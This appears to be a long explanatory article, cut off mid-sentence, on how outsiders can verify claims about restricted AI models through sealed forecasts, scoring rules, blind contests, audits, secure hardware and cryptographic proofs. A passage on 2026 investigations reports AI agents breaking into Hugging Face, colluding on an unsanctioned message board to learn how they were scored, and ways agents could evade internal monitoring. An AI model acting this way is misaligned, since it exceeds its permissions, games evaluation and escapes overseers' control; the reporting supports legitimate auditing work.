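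Some outputs are too dangerous to publish. A working attack on software is a nearly ideal certificate because anyone can run it and see whether it breaks in. For the same reason, its discoverer should give it to the software's maker and not to the public. Even a trusted laboratory might refuse to make a new toxin or a more transmissible virus to test it. The developer can publish a *commitment*, a cryptographic fingerprint of a hidden file that lets others check, once the file is released, that nobody has changed it. This would prove that the developer had not altered the design, but not that the design works.

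## Can predictions registered in advance test a restricted model's calibration?

Outsiders can judge a model's calibration without access to the model if the developer commits to a few hundred forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. They need many forecasts because they cannot judge a single probability on its own. A forecast made this way, with a time stamp to show when the developer committed to it, is a *preregistered prediction*. Past events make a weaker test because the model's training data may have included their outcomes.

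### Sealing the forecasts

Suppose a developer claims that its restricted model gives calibrated probabilities that enzyme variants will survive heating to 60°C. A test could run as follows.

1. Outsiders, such as a journal or a group of laboratories, choose variants that nobody has measured. They write down what counts as survival and how they will score the answers.
2. The developer runs the model on every variant and puts the probabilities in a file along with a long random number. It then computes a fingerprint of the file, 64 characters long with the common SHA-256 method, and publishes it in a register that someone else runs. This is the commitment.
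3. The laboratories heat the enzymes and record the results without having seen the forecasts.
4. The developer releases the file. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint, confirm that it matches, and score the forecasts.

Changing one digit in the file would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same fingerprint. The random number keeps the forecasts secret. Without it, a rival could work out a single forecast in whole percentages by fingerprinting all 101 possible files and seeing which one matched.

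A developer willing to reveal its forecasts early can publish them with a date instead of sealing them cryptographically. Sealing helps when the forecasts are commercially valuable or when seeing them might influence the people who measure the outcomes.

### How a developer could cheat

The fingerprint proves only that the file has not changed. A developer facing ten yes-or-no questions could register a fingerprint for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, using different names, and later reveal only the set that was entirely correct. To prevent this, the register's operators have to verify each entrant's identity, accept one fingerprint per entrant in each round, and list every fingerprint they accept.

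The same problem can arise when many honest entrants are tested. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters that gives entrants the current market price on some questions. It had tested 527 forecasters by August 11, 2026. Even if none could improve on the market price, a test with a 5% error rate would pass about 26 of them by luck. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten the market price and 442 had done worse.

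Comparing forecasts with the market price also guards against copying and easy questions. An entrant that repeats the price will look well calibrated if the market is, but it adds nothing. Similarly, a developer that chose its own enzymes could pick hundreds that obviously survive, forecast 99% for each, and be right. Outsiders should therefore choose the questions and compare the model with a simple baseline. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls for a new forecasting competition in which public and private decision makers nominate the questions. The suggestion is sensible, though Good Judgment has a stake in the contest because it sells forecasts that involve people.

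A developer might also open only the commitments that turned out well. The organizers can prevent this by holding a sealed copy of each file, or by announcing beforehand that an unopened file gets the worst possible score. A milder way to be selective is to skip individual questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus discourages this by ranking AI forecasters, or bots, on the sum of their scores rather than the average. In its spring 2026 tournament, two bots had averages that would have placed them in the top five, but they finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions.

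It is harder to ensure that the answers come only from the restricted model. The developer could use a stronger unreleased model, ask its chemists to correct the answers, or heat the enzymes in its own laboratory to find the answers. Cryptographic proofs that one model gave every answer could rule out some of this, but a fingerprint of the answers cannot. Organizers can at least leave little time for a secret experiment. CASP, a protein-structure contest, planned a shorter prediction window in 2026 for RNA and DNA targets because laboratories can determine some of those structures quickly.

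Organizers can avoid much of the problem by running the model themselves. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research mathematics problems that people had solved but not published. The organizers queried the models through their APIs, and each system got one attempt per problem with no human help. About thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system wrote them. The best system solved nine of the ten problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the solutions, referee reports and logs.

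First Proof also deducted points for wrong answers, so a system's score depended partly on how well it judged its chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), or 50% for a one-point penalty. But a test like this requires black-box access, which the developer of a restricted model may refuse, while sealed forecasts require only that the developer take part.

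### Scoring the forecasts

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The rule rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

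*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the term (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Reporting a probability higher or lower than the one the forecaster believes therefore makes the expected score worse.

The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It also rewards honesty, but it penalizes extreme confidence much more when the forecast is wrong. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.99% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite penalty. If people will use a model to rule out rare disasters, the logarithmic score is probably the better choice.

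Neither score measures only calibration. Suppose half of all enzyme variants survive. One forecaster gives every variant a 50% chance of surviving. A second sorts the variants into two equal groups, with survival rates of 90% and 10%, and predicts those rates. A third sorts them equally well but predicts 99% and 1%.

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every variant | Yes | 0.250 | 0.693 |
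| 90% or 10% | Yes | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 99% or 1% | No | 0.098 | 0.470 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives a chemist no useful information. The overconfident forecaster gets a much better Brier score, even though it is wrong ten times as often as its stated probabilities imply. The Brier score equals the variation in the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for sorting the cases. Here the variation is 0.25, the overconfident forecaster's reward is 0.16, and its penalty is only 0.0081. Because the overall score would barely reflect the miscalibration, the organizers also need to publish the full calibration table.

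Similarly, a model that matches people's Brier scores may not be well calibrated, as the events it rates 95% likely may not happen 95% of the time. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores, as of October 2025, of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

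### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose a model gives a set of claims 90%, and the organizers want to know whether the true rate is only 80%. They accept a 5% chance of failing a model that deserves its 90% and want an 80% chance of catching one that doesn't. With *p*₀ for the claimed rate and *p*₁ for the worse one, the usual approximation for the number of claims is

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]².

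| What the model claims | What the test should detect or rule out | Independent outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of claims are true | Only 80% are true | About 69 |
| 99% of claims are true | Only 97% are true | About 236 |
| A harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000 | It is at least that common | About 30,000, with no harm in any |

With 69 claims, a calibrated model would have about seven failures and an overconfident one about 14. The organizers would fail any model with 12 or more. An exact calculation shows that they would wrongly fail a calibrated model 4% of the time and catch the overconfident one only 75% of the time, so a careful organizer would add a few cases.

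The last row uses a simpler argument. If the harm occurred once in 10,000 cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases would be 0.9999ⁿ. That falls below 5% at 29,956 cases, so seeing no harm in that many cases gives 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. If the harm occurs once, the requirement rises to about 47,400 cases. A developer could collect that many for a routine laboratory measurement, but hardly for clinical trials.

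These numbers also hold only if the outcomes are independent. Suppose 70 variants come from seven enzyme families, ten from each, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The 70 results then carry about as much information as 19 independent ones.

### Protein structures and AlphaFold 2

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run blind tests of protein structure prediction every two years since 1994. It collects proteins whose structures laboratories have determined or are about to determine but have not made public. Entrants receive each protein's sequence and submit a predicted structure, which independent assessors compare with the experimental result. Assessors cannot compete in the part of the contest they judge (CASP, 2026). Entrants must publish an abstract describing their methods if they want recognition or a talk, but they don't have to hand over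 code or weights.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered the CASP protein-structure prediction contest in 2020. It scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the proteins, on a scale where 100 is a complete match with the experimental structure, and was far more accurate than any other entry. DeepMind did not publish the code until the following July, so for more than seven months scientists accepted a major advance based on predictions alone. They had good reason to, because DeepMind could not have looked up the answers, had not chosen the proteins, and was tested on the same ones as its rivals.

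The contest has since become harder. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), early rounds tested whether computer predictions were useful at all, while recent ones mostly test how close the field is to doing without experiments. The CASP call for targets describes an apparent plateau in some key areas in 2024. For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organizers sought targets that AI still predicts badly. These include immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, and proteins with few known evolutionary relatives. CASP's running tally lists 269 registered groups and 25,945 submissions.

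The results came out around the time of the conference in Rome that began on November 30. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had taken several first places. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their structures. It ranked first on single proteins and immune complexes, among other tasks. The supercomputer center, itself a competitor, supplied the news. The report gives ranks without accuracy scores, and a team can rank first on immune complexes while getting many of them wrong.

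CASP tests calibration as well as accuracy, because entrants estimate how far each part of their predicted structure may be from the truth. The organizers consider a structure without such estimates of very limited value, and have found entrants' estimates for their own protein models consistently reliable. CASP17 was the first round to assess entrants' own estimates for RNA, DNA and drug-like molecules.

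Outsiders can sometimes convert a model's confidence scores into probabilities. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) did this for AlphaFold's predictions of where two proteins touch. It used isotonic calibration, which matches scores to observed success rates without ever giving a higher score a lower probability. This produced a well-calibrated probability that a prediction meets a set standard of quality. The method needs only scores and known outcomes, so it would work for a restricted model too. A user would have to check the conversion again after a model update, or before applying it to an unfamiliar kind of protein.

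CASP has some ties to the companies it tests. John Jumper of Google DeepMind sits on its scientific advisory board. DeepMind also agreed in 2025 to a one-time gift that would support CASP for about a year, according to a report by the news site STAT relayed by the forum user boboviz (2025). The blind design limits what a sponsor could gain, since a donation doesn't give it access to unpublished structures. A sponsor could more easily influence which kinds of protein the contest includes.

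### Earthquakes

Seismologists went further and gave their forecasting programs to the people who would score them. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, or CSEP, began in 2007 and set up testing centers in several countries. For many of its experiments, researchers install their code at a center, which generates the forecasts automatically. The researchers can't revise the program after an earthquake or leave out a month of poor forecasts. Of the tests described here, this one gives the scorers the most access, so a developer worried about theft would be less likely to accept it than the others.

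CSEP grew out of a five-year experiment in California that shows how slowly such evidence builds up. *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts in California* (2011), by Lee and colleagues, reports that six participants submitted nine complete forecasts. Each gave the chance of a magnitude 4.95 or larger earthquake in each of 7,682 map squares from 2006 through 2010. In that time 31 such earthquakes occurred, in 22 squares. One was a large earthquake near the Mexican border in April 2010, and Lee and colleagues link 16 of the others to it.

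Thousands of squares therefore provided far fewer than 31 independent events. These were enough to show that some maps identified the dangerous places better than others, but far too few to check whether a 1% forecast corresponded to a 1% chance in every part of the state.

### Hurricanes

Evidence accumulates much faster for hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each active storm and later compares it with a reconstruction of the storm's path. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring for 2025. A model's skill is the percentage by which its error falls below that of a baseline, which uses only the storm's current motion and the history of past storms. A model has to be available at least two-thirds of the time to enter the comparison, and all models are scored on the same cases,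 so no model can score better by missing the hard ones.

In 2025, DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the National Hurricane Center's (NHC) official Atlantic track forecasts at 12 to 72 hours, and its lead grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results through September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors for five-day forecasts were up to 30% smaller than the official ones. Its wind strength forecasts were only about as accurate as the NHC's, and a method that combines several models did better than both.

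Those figures included no Atlantic hurricanes, because the season's first formed in October. That storm, Isaias, struck near Destin, Florida. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models initially pointed to southeastern Louisiana. The forecast was impressive, but it adds only one storm to the record.

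Outsiders had far more access here than they do to a typical restricted model. DeepMind displays its forecasts publicly as it makes them, so it can't withdraw a bad one unnoticed. In August 2026 it released code and weights. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says the release covers the model that ran during the hurricane season and a later update that went into operation in October. By September 2026 the company's website was already showing forecasts from a newer experimental system, WeatherNext 3, so anyone citing the live record has to check which version made the forecasts.

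DeepMind's best-known claim, that its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, rests on storms from 2023 and 2024. The live results are better evidence because its researchers could already know how those earlier storms had behaved. The people who score the forecasts are not fully independent of DeepMind. James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, is a co-author of DeepMind's paper, as are Cangialosi and Martinez. This matters less than it would if scoring required judgment, since anyone with the forecasts and the storm's path can recalculate the distance between them.

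Track error measures accuracy, not calibration. A calibration table for hurricane-force winds would need the model's probabilities of such winds at many places. DeepMind now generates 1,000 possible futures for each storm, which makes these probabilities easy to produce. The National Hurricane Center already checks the calibration of its own forecasts of whether storms will form. In 2025 its two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, but when its seven-day forecasts gave lower probabilities, storms formed somewhat more often than predicted.

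### Bots against professional forecasters

The fourth test covers current events. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. It hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. Each team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts.

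The bot team finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier it had trailed by 20 points. Metaculus uses a form of the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, trailing by 20 points means giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the other side did, and trailing by 1.25 points means about 1% lower. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap shrank to 0.26 points in the summer.

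Neither result in 2026 was statistically significant, and Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie. Judging by the spread of the spring scores, a test would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1.25-point advantage for the professionals. Ninety-nine questions were plenty to detect the earlier gap of 20 points.

Metaculus could score the bots without access to their code or to the language models many of them call. It published the code of its own bots, and some other entrants did the same. The maker of GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, did not, and Metaculus repeats the maker's description of the bot without vouching for it. The scores are valid however the bot works. But the questions were about politics, business and technology, and good forecasts of car deliveries are weak evidence that the same model would forecast a new drug's toxicity well.

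### Questions that take decades

All these tests depend on outcomes that are known within a few years. A model might also estimate the chance that a drug causes dementia thirty years later, or that buried nuclear waste leaks this century. People have to decide what to do long before anyone can score such forecasts.

Organizers can ask the model to predict intermediate outcomes, such as whether a drug raises a blood marker within two years. This is useful, but a model can predict the marker well and still be wrong about how the marker relates to dementia. Organizers can also ask the model to predict past outcomes using only information available at the time. This test is convincing only if the model's training data end before the outcome, and with a restricted model the developer has to vouch for the cutoff date.

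Another option is to have the model predict what an expert panel will conclude in five years. The answer comes sooner, but a model could score well by learning what experts tend to believe, including their mistakes. Waiting for outcomes doesn't help with very rare events, because a facility that produces one observation a year would need 30,000 years without an event to show that its annual risk is below 1 in 10,000.

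### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Unlike a hurricane, people can respond to a forecast and change the outcome. If a model's published forecast gives an 80% chance of a measles outbreak in a city, officials may vaccinate more children and prevent it, so the forecast looks wrong because they acted on it.

Sealing the forecast solves the measurement problem, since nobody can react to a number they haven't seen. But the sealed test may not show how the model would perform once people rely on it. Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance if nobody issues a warning, and each percentage point in a public forecast lowers that chance by 0.6 points. A sealed forecast of 80% would be calibrated, but after a public forecast of 80%, outbreaks would occur only 32% of the time. A calibrated public forecast would be 50%, because 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50.

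If the chance of an event changes smoothly with the announced forecast, at least one forecast, and possibly more, will match the chance that results from publishing it. A forecast that a bank has a 2% chance of collapse may reassure depositors, while a forecast of 90% may start a run that makes it true. Both can be calibrated, so people can't use a calibration test to decide which one they should want. Bengio and colleagues' proposed guardrail is meant to catch this problem when it withholds a forecast that could sway an election.

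Organizers can measure how publishing forecasts affects outcomes by publishing a random half and sealing the rest. If events forecast at 80% happen 79% of the time when the forecasts are sealed and 55% when they are public, the public's reaction probably explains the difference. Officials may reasonably refuse to keep an outbreak warning secret for an experiment, so this method works best when little is at stake.

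Some forecasts prevent the events that would test them. A drug company that sees a model forecast a 90% chance of failure may cancel its trial, leaving no result to score. If the organizers drop canceled trials from the scoring, they lose many of the model's most pessimistic forecasts and test it mainly on drugs it rated more likely to succeed.

### A good average can hide a bad subject

A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the subject that matters most. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to each of 900 claims about ordinary chemistry, of which 828 prove true, and to each of 100 claims about pathogens, of which 72 prove true. Overall, 90% of the 1,000 claims are true, which matches the assigned probability. But 28% of the pathogen claims are false, almost three times the 10% that the assigned probability implies.

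Local 10 describes the European weather center's newer AI model as very promising on hurricane tracks in 2025. But the model vastly underestimated how strong storms would become, so its wind strength forecasts were worse than a simple forecast from historical averages. In August 2026 the center introduced a correction, which cut the error to a third of its original size when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. Users found the fault because meteorologists score track and strength separately.

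Test organizers therefore have to name in advance the subjects that matter and collect enough cases in each. At 69 claims per subject, twenty subjects require 1,380 claims. With a 5% error rate, even a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to fail in one of the twenty subjects by chance, so organizers should run a second test after a single failure. CASP concentrates on known weak areas, which takes less work but finds only the weaknesses that someone already suspects.

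### Checking forecasts before the outcomes arrive

Outsiders can test some forecasts without waiting for the outcomes by using *consistency checks*, which test whether a model's probabilities fit together. If a model gives a 30% chance of a leak by 2040, it can't sensibly give a 25% chance of one by 2060. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen have to add up to 100%. The chance that two events both happen has to equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first.

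A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, whatever happens later. Suppose a model gives 60% to a leak and 50% to no leak. Changing these to 55% and 45% improves the total Brier score whether or not the leak happens, from 0.41 to 0.405 if it does and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

Tracking how a model's forecasts change over time is useful for distant questions because it can reveal poor calibration before the outcomes are known. A calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict which way its own forecast will move, because it should already have taken that into account. If a model's forecasts for 2060 tend to rise gradually year after year across many unrelated questions, the model is probably reacting too slowly to evidence.

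There is some evidence that consistency is correlated with accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues generated sets of logically related questions and measured each inconsistency in forecasting systems' answers by the guaranteed profit a gambler could make from it. Systems with fewer inconsistencies tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

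Passing the checks is still weak evidence, because probabilities can be perfectly consistent with each other and still be uninformative or false. A developer that sees all the questions before sealing its answers can also run a short program to make the answers consistent, without improving the model's knowledge of enzymes. Outsiders with black-box access can make this harder by asking related questions in separate sessions, mixed in with hundreds of others.

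## What can independent auditors establish while the model stays closed?

A developer can let an auditor examine a model without releasing it to the public. What the auditor can establish depends on what the developer lets them see.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. *Grey-box access* reveals some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *Outside-the-box access* covers the material around the model, including training data, code, documentation and the developer's test results.

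| What the auditor gets | Question it helps answer | What can still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How accurate is the model on new cases, and does it repeat its answers? | Failures on questions nobody thought to ask |
| Probabilities and sampling controls | How close did the model come to a different answer? | A confident choice of words may still be wrong |
| Reasoning traces | What evidence and steps did the model write down first? | The written steps may not be what led to the answer |
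| Weights | Which internal features does the answer depend on? | Researchers can interpret only parts of a large network |
| Training records | Had the model already seen the answer? | The records may be incomplete |

In the earlier example, a laboratory asks a model which of five proteins binds a target. An auditor who can only send queries has to ask about 385 times to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often the model picks the third protein. If the developer reveals next-word probabilities, one query can be enough, provided the model answers immediately. If the model reasons first, the auditor still has to sample many chains of reasoning, because each may lead to a different choice.

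A reasoning trace, which the model writes before its answer, is better evidence than an explanation requested afterward. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced them.

Access to the weights also helps an auditor test whether the model favors whichever protein the prompt hints the laboratory prefers. An auditor who can only query the model can vary the hint a few hundred times and look for changed answers, but finding none doesn't rule the problem out. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's internal state, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't do this.

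### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without repairing the underlying fault. Queries also test the whole product at once, so if a question about a toxin gets a poor answer, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter replaced its reply. Queries can reveal failures, but no finite number of them can rule failures out.

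*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that the results reflect the system's actual behavior, whatever its internal design. Stronger access carries more risk, so the paper discusses in which contexts auditors need it.

What auditors can establish probably depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its model identifies binders 80% of the time, querying the model about unpublished cases is the right test, and inspecting the weights would add little. If the developer claims that the model never invents a measurement, auditors could disprove this by finding a counterexample, but failing to find one wouldn't prove the claim.

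In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found little public evidence of outside audits that did much more than query leading closed models. Two years later, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. The top two levels are not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer.

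Two investigations in 2026 showed what auditors can learn with deeper access. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Outsiders who could only query the model would have been very unlikely to discover the message board.

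In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. Neither investigation concerned scientific accuracy, but both support Casper and colleagues' argument, because the auditors uncovered facts about the company that its models' answers would not have revealed.

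Developers object that deeper access could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, perhaps using code they first developed on a mock model. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites.

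### Having an agency rerun the work

Economists who use confidential tax or health records have a similar problem to scientists who use a restricted model, because referees can't open the data. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (2019) proposed that a specialized agency, accredited by the organizations that produce the data, rerun the analysis for everyone else. France has such an agency, cascad, which works with CASD, the national center that gives researchers secure access to confidential data.

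A review goes roughly like this.

1. The researcher sends in the manuscript, the code, a guide to using it and instructions for obtaining the data.
2. The authorities responsible for the data, notably France's committee on statistical confidentiality, give permission for the review.
3. A cascad reviewer opens a copy of the same data in a secure environment separate from the researcher's, and runs the code.
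4. The reviewer compares the output with every table and figure in the manuscript. If they match, cascad certifies the result.

CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot, so the service works but is still small. Readers can't check a certification mechanically, as they can a formal proof, so they have to trust the certifying agency, cascad. CASD's *call for projects* describes cascad as a non-profit whose funders include the French national research center CNRS, the business school HEC Paris and the University of Orléans. These funders are unlikely to have a stake in whether a particular regression can be reproduced.

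A similar agency could check work that used a restricted model. Its reviewer would visit the developer, run each of a paper's prompts a hundred times on the version the paper used, and report how often the model gave the published answers. The weights would stay on the developer's premises. The developer would have to keep old versions usable for years, which is probably a larger burden than the reviewer's time.

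Like any reproduction, the rerun would repeat the authors' own mistakes, such as mislabeled samples.

In the French arrangement, the statistical office that keeps the data secret usually has no stake in an economist's conclusions. That advantage would be hard to copy with AI, because the developer that keeps the model closed is often also the one making the claim. The developer therefore shouldn't accredit the agency.

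TRACE, a project on certifying research computations, suggests certifying the original run as it happens, so that nobody has to repeat it. Secure hardware can do something like this for an AI model.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can create a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area whose memory stays encrypted even to the computer's owner. The processor can also produce an *attestation*, a signed record of the software it loaded. It signs with a secret key that software should not be able to extract, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

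Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to let an auditor test a model when neither side trusts the other.

1. The sealed environment starts up, creates an encryption key and attests to the software it is running.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and scoring code.
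3. The environment runs the test. The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights.
4. It releases a single score with an attestation that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, questions and code. A public log records this.
5. When someone later queries the model, a fresh attestation links the reply to the same fingerprint, so the user knows that the tested model answered.

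With this method, outsiders could confirm a score like OpenAI's on LabWorkBench while the questions stayed private.

Schnabl and colleagues tried it with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit in the available memory. Their hardware could not use graphics processors, the chips that normally run AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar hardware without the sealed environment and $0.12 on a graphics processor. In the sealed environment, a calibration test of 800 claims with 1,000 tokens each would cost about $46 and take five days on one machine. A laboratory could easily afford that, so the main obstacles were speed and model size.

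Newer chips have reduced both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a protected area that spans several graphics processors, with encrypted links between them, so a model no longer has to fit on one chip.

The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that the chip's security holds. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret of one generation of AMD server processors using software alone. *PAL*M* (2026), which presents a system for attesting to the properties of large generative models, assumes that the processors work as described and does not cover physical attacks. Such attacks are a concern if the developer being audited owns the servers and can open them.

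Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from different manufacturers, so that a developer would have to defeat every manufacturer's hardware to forge a consistent result. However, an attacker could steal the weights or the test questions by breaking into just one manufacturer's hardware.

### Proving that a committed model gave an answer

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A developer can use one to show that a particular model gave a particular answer to a question while keeping the model's weights secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the systems that do this, most of which follow a similar sequence.

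1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on the question and records every intermediate value.
3. It rewrites the calculation as equations in whole numbers modulo a large prime. Matrix multiplications become long sums, and functions that don't fit this form become lookups in a fixed table.
4. It produces a proof that the recorded values satisfy all the equations and that the weights match the commitment.
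5. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, without learning the weights.

Step 4 often relies on the *sumcheck protocol*, which lets a checker confirm the sum of many terms without adding them up. Suppose the developer claims that 2²⁰ terms, about a million, add up to *v*. The developer sends a short polynomial *g* for which *g*(0) should be the sum of half the terms and *g*(1) the sum of the other half. The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = *v*, picks a random number *r*, and asks the developer to show that *g*(*r*) is the correct value of a new sum with half as many terms. After 20 rounds only one term remains, and the checker can test it directly.

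If *v* is wrong, the developer has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, and the checker chooses *r* from about 2²⁵⁶ numbers. The false polynomial therefore almost certainly gives a false value at *r*, which the developer has to defend in the next round. The last false claim concerns a single term, and the checker catches it.

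Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one is slow. According to Xia and colleagues, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter and token, and reports 30.2 picoseconds for zkLLM and 0.56 for the newer FlashProve, which ran on faster hardware. At FlashProve's rate, the 803-second proof would take about 15 seconds. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve still takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a normal service takes to process the same prompt.

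Proving every answer would be impractical for a company serving millions of customers, but verifying a scientific result may not require it. If a paper depends on 50 answers, the developer only has to prove those 50. Even at zkLLM's speed, that would take about 11 hours for prompts of that length.

A more basic difficulty is that these systems usually prove a whole-number version of the model, while the real one uses rounded decimals. Song points out that the two versions' outputs can diverge over a long answer, so an honest developer may be unable to prove an answer the real model gave.

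FlashProve-Next avoids this by leaving the model unchanged and checking a random sample of its steps, allowing for rounding. By default, it tolerates faults in less than half of the computation and less than half of the generated tokens. That is enough to catch a developer that uses a cheaper model for the whole response. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the developer would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. Lowering the limit to 10% increases the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and the work of producing the proof about 6.6-fold.

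Those limits suit customers who worry about paying for a model they didn't get, but are less suitable for science, where a single word can be the whole result. A developer could run the right model, change "protein 2" to "protein 3" in its answer, and probably pass. Song explicitly excludes small changes like this from the guarantee.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking even less of the computation. The checker picks one output of the network and traces a random path back to the input, recalculating one neuron in each layer. The researchers first tried checking neurons at random, but most of those checks passed even when the models gave different answers, because the models often differed only in their late layers. Checking a full path worked much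 better in their tests. The method is meant to detect a substantially different model, and it reveals some of the model's internal values, which a developer of restricted models may not accept.

Even a complete proof that a model produced an answer doesn't show whether the developer discarded other runs. The developer could ask the same question a thousand times, choose the answer it liked, and prove that the model produced it. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to the questions and the random numbers before running the model.

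### Testing for a substituted model

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs need the developer's cooperation, but outsiders can run statistical tests without it to check whether a service is using the model it advertises. This matters to scientists as well as customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who chooses a model for its known abilities and unknowingly gets answers from a weaker one.

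One of the newest tests is *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the service, then runs the advertised model independently and measures how surprising it would find each reply. A token's surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The score for a reply is

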